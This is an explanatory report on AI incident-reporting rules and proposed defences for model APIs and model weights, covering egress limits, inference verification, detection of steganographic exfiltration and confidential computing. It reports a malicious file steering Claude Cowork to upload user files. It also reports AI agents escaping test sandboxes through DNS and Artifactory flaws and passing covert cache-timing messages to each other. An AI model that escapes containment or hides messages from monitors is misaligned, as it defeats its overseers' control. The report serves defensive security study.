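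The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act defines a serious incident mainly as harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, and sets a five-day deadline for a first report.

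Starting 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Most cases in the table involved prompts, keys or reasoning, with no known theft of weights or physical injury. Europe's older data protection law, the GDPR, is more likely to apply to them. If an insurer's claim letter reaches a hospital by mistake, the insurer generally must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. An AI provider that handles the letter on the insurer's behalf must tell the insurer without undue delay. The insurer can't decide whether to notify the regulator from a public bulletin alone, because it needs to know whether the fault affected its letters and who received them.

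## Proposed protections for model-serving systems

Security researchers and AI companies have proposed protections that would make model APIs harder to break into, which these reporting laws don't do. Much of that work concerns weights, because a provider can't recall them after a theft the way it can cancel a stolen key.

### Five levels of security for weights

Many of the proposals use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights. It also estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight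 Exfiltration*, summarise its five security levels like this:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading institutions with strong hacking abilities |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

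Most of the intruders in the earlier sections, such as the Mythos group and METR's thief, would rank near the bottom of this scale. But the levels measure only how well weights are protected, so a provider could reach SL4 and still lose its customers' prompts through a reseller.

In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposed the first version of a standard for data centres that need the scale's highest level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July, applies the same approach to know-how such as training methods, and sets out 44 kinds of attack and five levels of its own. Know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories rather than kept in a single file, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a look at someone's screen to steal it.

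### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are easier to guard than know-how because they are so large. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in about 28 hours. If an egress limit, which caps outgoing data, allows only 2 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 500 days, and by then the company may well have replaced the model. Anthropic included egress limits in its 2025 ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter protections for its more capable models.

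The cap has to apply to the whole network. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each share of the terabyte would be 100 megabytes, so if every server had its own cap of 10 megabytes a second, the thief would have everything in ten seconds. Rounding the weights to half a byte each before sending them would halve the time, though the stolen model would probably be somewhat less accurate.

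A cap also only delays a theft, and the provider has to notice it in that time. A delay of 28 hours is short, given that strangers used METR's key for three weeks and Claude Mythos Preview for at least two. The main drawback is that staff have good reasons to move large files, such as copying a new model to another data centre. They need exceptions, which a thief can look for.

Companies can also restrict which addresses a system can send data to, but an approved address may allow more than they intended. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps its programs separate from the real one. The virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API. InfoQ (2026) reports that a malicious file caused Claude to upload the user's files through that approved API to an account the attacker controlled. Anthropic then added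 a proxy that accepts only the access token issued to that virtual machine, which blocks the attacker's account. Anthropic wrote that many of its most surprising security failures have involved boundaries of this kind.

Responses to customers have to leave the network regardless of what is on the list, so an attacker who controls the inference server can hide weights in them. A simple filter would catch long strings of numbers, and a better one could use a second language model to flag text that reads oddly. Both would miss an attacker who only chooses between words that fit equally well. If "late" stands for 0 and "overdue" stands for 1, each such choice sends one bit to an accomplice posing as a customer. Hiding a message in innocent text like this is called steganography.

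An egress limit has to let the model's answers through, so it can't be very strict. At about four bytes a token, 2 gigabytes holds only 500 million tokens of text. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a provider with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. An attacker who could fill all of that traffic with hidden data would steal the one-terabyte model in a day.

### Checking that an answer came from the model

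Rinberg and colleagues propose repeating some of the server's work on a second machine that the attacker doesn't control. This is possible because the randomness in a model's answers comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have chosen.

One common method turns the seed into a random offset for each token, adds the offset to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose an answer to the insurer so far reads "The claim was":

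| Next token | Logit | Offset from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| valid | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| denied | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The server should choose "valid". If the answer contains "late", something went wrong.

The mismatch need not have been an attack, because uncompromised servers also produce different outputs now and then. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on how many requests they are handling, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. If the top two totals had been 2.600 and 2.599, rounding could have swapped them, but it is very unlikely to close a gap of 0.3. The second machine therefore estimates how likely each token is to result from rounding differences and flags the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, an attacker has to hide the message only in tokens where the top totals are nearly tied,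 which are rare.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information an attacker could send undetected to less than 0.5%. At the example rate of 1,000 gigabytes a day, that leaves less than 5 gigabytes a day for stolen weights, so copying one terabyte would take more than 200 days. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1 in 100 in the abstract but 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, in the introduction. If these are rates per token, the first could mean three flags in an honest 300-token answer, and the second only one flag in about 33 such answers.

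The check takes fairly little computing time. The second machine already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating them one by one. It also needs to check only a random sample.

The result holds only if the second machine is uncompromised, the provider keeps a log of every prompt, answer and seed that nobody can secretly alter, and the attacker can't predict which answers the provider will check. The paper also assumes that the attacker can't use side channels, which is a strong assumption. A compromised server could send every token correctly and hide the weights in the timing of the packets, and checking the text would not detect this. The method doesn't help if the model itself has learned to reveal its weights, because the second machine would produce the same answer.

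### A patient attacker

A patient attacker can leave so little evidence in each answer that no single answer looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested how well the earlier method handles such attacks. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

The tested rule raised an alarm at the first token that was both an unlikely result of rounding and outside the model's top eight choices. It caught none of the attackers who didn't know the seed, because they used only the model's top choices. It also raised a false alarm on every set of 250 honest answers, because rounding occasionally changes an unusual token. The test is slightly unfair to the earlier paper, which left open how a company should combine flags over time, but a company using the rule in this form would have had only false alarms.

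Their replacement combines weak evidence from many answers in a running score, which starts at 1. Here is a simplified version with invented figures. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a disagreement with a fairly wide gap. Each answer with such a disagreement multiplies the score by 5.5, and each answer without one halves it. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

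so the score has no tendency to grow. If an attack raises the share from 10% to half of all answers, every two answers multiply the score by about 2.75. After about a dozen answers it passes 200, and the alarm goes off.

An honest server's score has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. This limit follows from a theorem about fair bets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add 0.5 percentage points for errors in measuring the honest rate, which brings the limit to 1%. The table gives some of their results.

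| Does the attacker know the seed? | Model | Hidden bits per token | Caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | all four | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100% |
| Yes | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Yes | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Yes | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Yes | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The new method raised no false alarms. But the researchers made their 1,000 honest sequences for each model by resampling a much smaller set of answers, so the result is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent sequences would provide.

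An attacker who knows the seed can tell exactly where the near-ties are and can hide their activity among ordinary rounding errors. The attack worked best on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two mixture-of-experts models whose outputs were inconsistent three to four times as often as those of the other two models. Four models were too few to tell whether that design was the cause.

The number of tokens an undetected attacker needs depends on the size of the target. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 260 trillion tokens of answers. For comparison, OpenRouter handled about 115 trillion tokens in a week in September. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or around 30 answers of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

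Their guarantee against false alarms also holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay as they were when the provider measured the honest rate. A provider that changes any of them may have to measure the rate again.

### Hardware that hides the weights from its operator

Confidential computing is meant to stop an intruder from reading the weights. Phala and NEAR AI already sell it to protect customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that can protect prompts, weights or both, even from someone who controls the machine's operating system.

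The processor sets aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read. The weights get into it like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the key in a separate key service. Anyone may store the encrypted file, since it is useless without the key.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the software in it and signs a document that contains them.
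3. The enclave sends this document to the key service, along with a new public key of its own.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The insurer's program could check the same signed document before it sends a claim letter, and then encrypt the letter so that only the enclave can read it.

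The model also has to run on graphics processors or similar chips, which are separate from the main processor. Some of these, such as NVIDIA's H100, can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them internally. With chips that lack this feature, the enclave must send the weights unencrypted, which the paper describes as "not airtight". The paper also considers only a single chip, not the connections between several. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. The design therefore leaves an important gap for the largest models, which are probably the ones thieves want most.

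The security of the weights depends heavily on who controls the key service. A cloud company's key service is the easiest choice, but then an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can change the list of approved software and decrypt everything. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's report requires keys that never leave an enclave. That is harder to build, because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose their keys when they restart. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. They also raise the possibility of training such a model inside an enclave, so that even its owner never has direct access to the weights.

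The signed document proves which software is running, but that software may still have flaws, as SGLang did at NEAR AI. Old versions are especially dangerous. If the owner forgets to remove a faulty version from the approved list, an intruder can start that version, wait for it to receive the key, and then break into it.

To reduce these risks, the owner should put as little software as possible in the enclave and have outsiders check that the finished program matches its source code. Both take work, because an inference server usually comes with many other components, as vLLM did with FFmpeg, and every update needs a new fingerprint and approval. Engineers also lose their usual debugging tools, because anything that lets them look inside a running enclave would help an intruder do the same.

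Encrypting data on its way to and from the chips takes some time, but the paper gives no measurements of how much the protection slows a model down. The effect probably depends on the workload, because a server sends the weights to the chips only when it loads the model, but sends prompts and receives answers constantly.

Flaws in the hardware would weaken the guarantee for everyone who relies on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list attacks in which someone with physical access recovers data from memory chips or an intruder infers secrets from the processor's cache, its small store of recently used data. If someone stole the key that signs the documents, they could pass off any program as approved. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes a practical case of cache leakage, in which AI agents in a test at OpenAI sent each other messages by changing data in the processor's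 cache and measuring how long it took to load. The agents also escaped from what were, as far as is known, ordinary virtual machines. The test therefore doesn't show that enclaves can be broken, but an enclave also shares a processor with programs its owner doesn't trust.

Anthropic says it is researching and building confidential inference. Some companies already sell it, including Cohere, which promises in its *Security Model* to protect prompts and answers even from the operator of the infrastructure. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, one writer estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027.

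### Permissions, keys and logs

Simpler measures are more useful against people who misuse an API without breaking into the machines behind it. Enclaves and egress limits would not have stopped the Mythos group, because its members sent ordinary requests and received ordinary answers.

| Protection | What it stops or limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each model and caller | use of an unreleased model by someone who knows its name | staff must update permissions whenever a partner's work changes |
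| Keys that expire quickly | use of a key found in old public code | programs must keep fetching new keys, and stop if they can't |
| Spending limits | heavy use of a stolen key | an honest customer may hit the limit in a busy week |
| Separate systems for unreleased models | access through a public menu or an ordinary key | duplicate equipment and slower testing |
| Isolation between tenants | one customer reading another's prompts or models | more idle hardware and more permissions to maintain |
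| Short retention of logs | theft of old prompts | less evidence when something goes wrong |

Other fixes described earlier protect particular features. They include separate caches for each customer, limits on combining log probabilities with logit bias, and encrypted reasoning blocks that work only for their owner.

Per-model permissions are the most direct protection against callers who guess a model's name. They work best if a new model is closed to all callers until they are individually granted access, since people notice a missing permission sooner than an extra one. A company can apply a similar rule to its staff. An older statement by Anthropic recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs access ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason.

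The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day. A limit of $2,000 a day would have kept the total to $42,000. But METR's evaluations can be very large, so it might have needed a limit high enough to allow much of the theft. An alert for unusually high spending would have interfered less with its work.

Making keys expire quickly would have helped xAI, whose leaked key still worked 59 days after the first warning. It helps less against thieves who act fast, such as those who tested Dragos's planted keys within hours. It also fails if the intruder controls the machine that fetches the new keys. METR's thief had set up a way back into the server and could have collected each new key as it arrived.

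When a company keeps unreleased models on separate systems, it has to look for services that both sides still share. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that had no direct internet access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI (2026) wrote that one of the models involved was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. This separated the model thoroughly, but researchers lost access to it.

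A provider that keeps logs of prompts for seven days instead of 30 leaves an intruder less than a quarter as much to steal, but in a case like METR's, it would have lost most of the evidence before it began to investigate. Rinberg and colleagues' method also requires a record of every prompt and answer, at least until the provider has chosen and checked its sample, which is hard to reconcile with Zero Data Retention. A provider could reduce the conflict by checking the sample within minutes and deleting the rest, or by keeping the times and account numbers of requests for longer than their text.

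### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI's most detailed recent account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, came out on 23 October 2026. It covers the systems on which OpenAI trains and tests models, and mainly addresses the risk of a model breaking out of them.

OpenAI began tightening its protections after the Hugging Face break-in in July. By August, it had isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut back permanent permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had also started to monitor more of its models' tool use. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI wrote that the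 stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

An incident on 20 September tested these measures. A model in training had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool didn't help. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that the model found a fault in the DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this in under 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand. The DNS fault let data through only very slowly. A thief under an egress limit of 10 megabytes a second could have taken 90 gigabytes in that time, so a slow response can use up much of the delay that such a limit provides.

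OpenAI paused its frontier training, then resumed it on 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models, and runs most of its evaluations, without live internet access. The models train on a stored copy of part of the web.

The systems still need some outside connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had teams of its own models attack these services, and the models found flaws in almost every one that gave them limited access to the internet. OpenAI's summary sounds more reassuring, saying the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Both can be true, but the second depends on the monitoring, and in September the monitoring worked but the shutdown failed. OpenAI has since patched the flaws and tightened its network rules.

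In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also committed to using its strongest models to attack its own defences continuously.

Complete separation would be far more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. A model API can't be cut off this way because it has to accept requests from the internet and send answers back. The October measures may close some routes for stealing a model in training, but OpenAI points out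 that a released model sits on different systems with different risks.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's egress limits are more directly relevant to the theft of weights.

Google Cloud has promised to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws, which helps customers learn about a flaw after it is fixed but doesn't prevent theft. The reporting deadline in the European code of practice, which all three companies have signed, doesn't prevent theft either.

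### What outsiders can check

A customer can test some protections without the provider's help. It can request a model it has no right to use and check whether the server refuses. It can also time replies to look for a shared cache, or plant secrets in its prompts as Dragos did, though finding nothing is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

Nobody outside a provider can measure its egress limits, see which staff can read the weights, or confirm that it has deleted a log. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on managing security risks, but a customer can't tell from a published policy whether staff follow it. OpenAI's safety decisions may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither body is independent of the organisation.

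The outside group METR tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and thezvi summed up the result as "More work left to do." External evaluators cautioned that they had not verified all the repairs OpenAI described in October, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies be required to write a structured, evidence-based argument that a major training run is safe before they continue it. If companies published these arguments, outsiders could at least look for gaps in them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

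Confidential computing could let an insurer that sends claim letters to a model API check which software will read them, without needing an inspector. The insurer's program could run this check each time it connected. The insurer would still have to trust the chip's maker, and someone would need to have read the software to know what it does.
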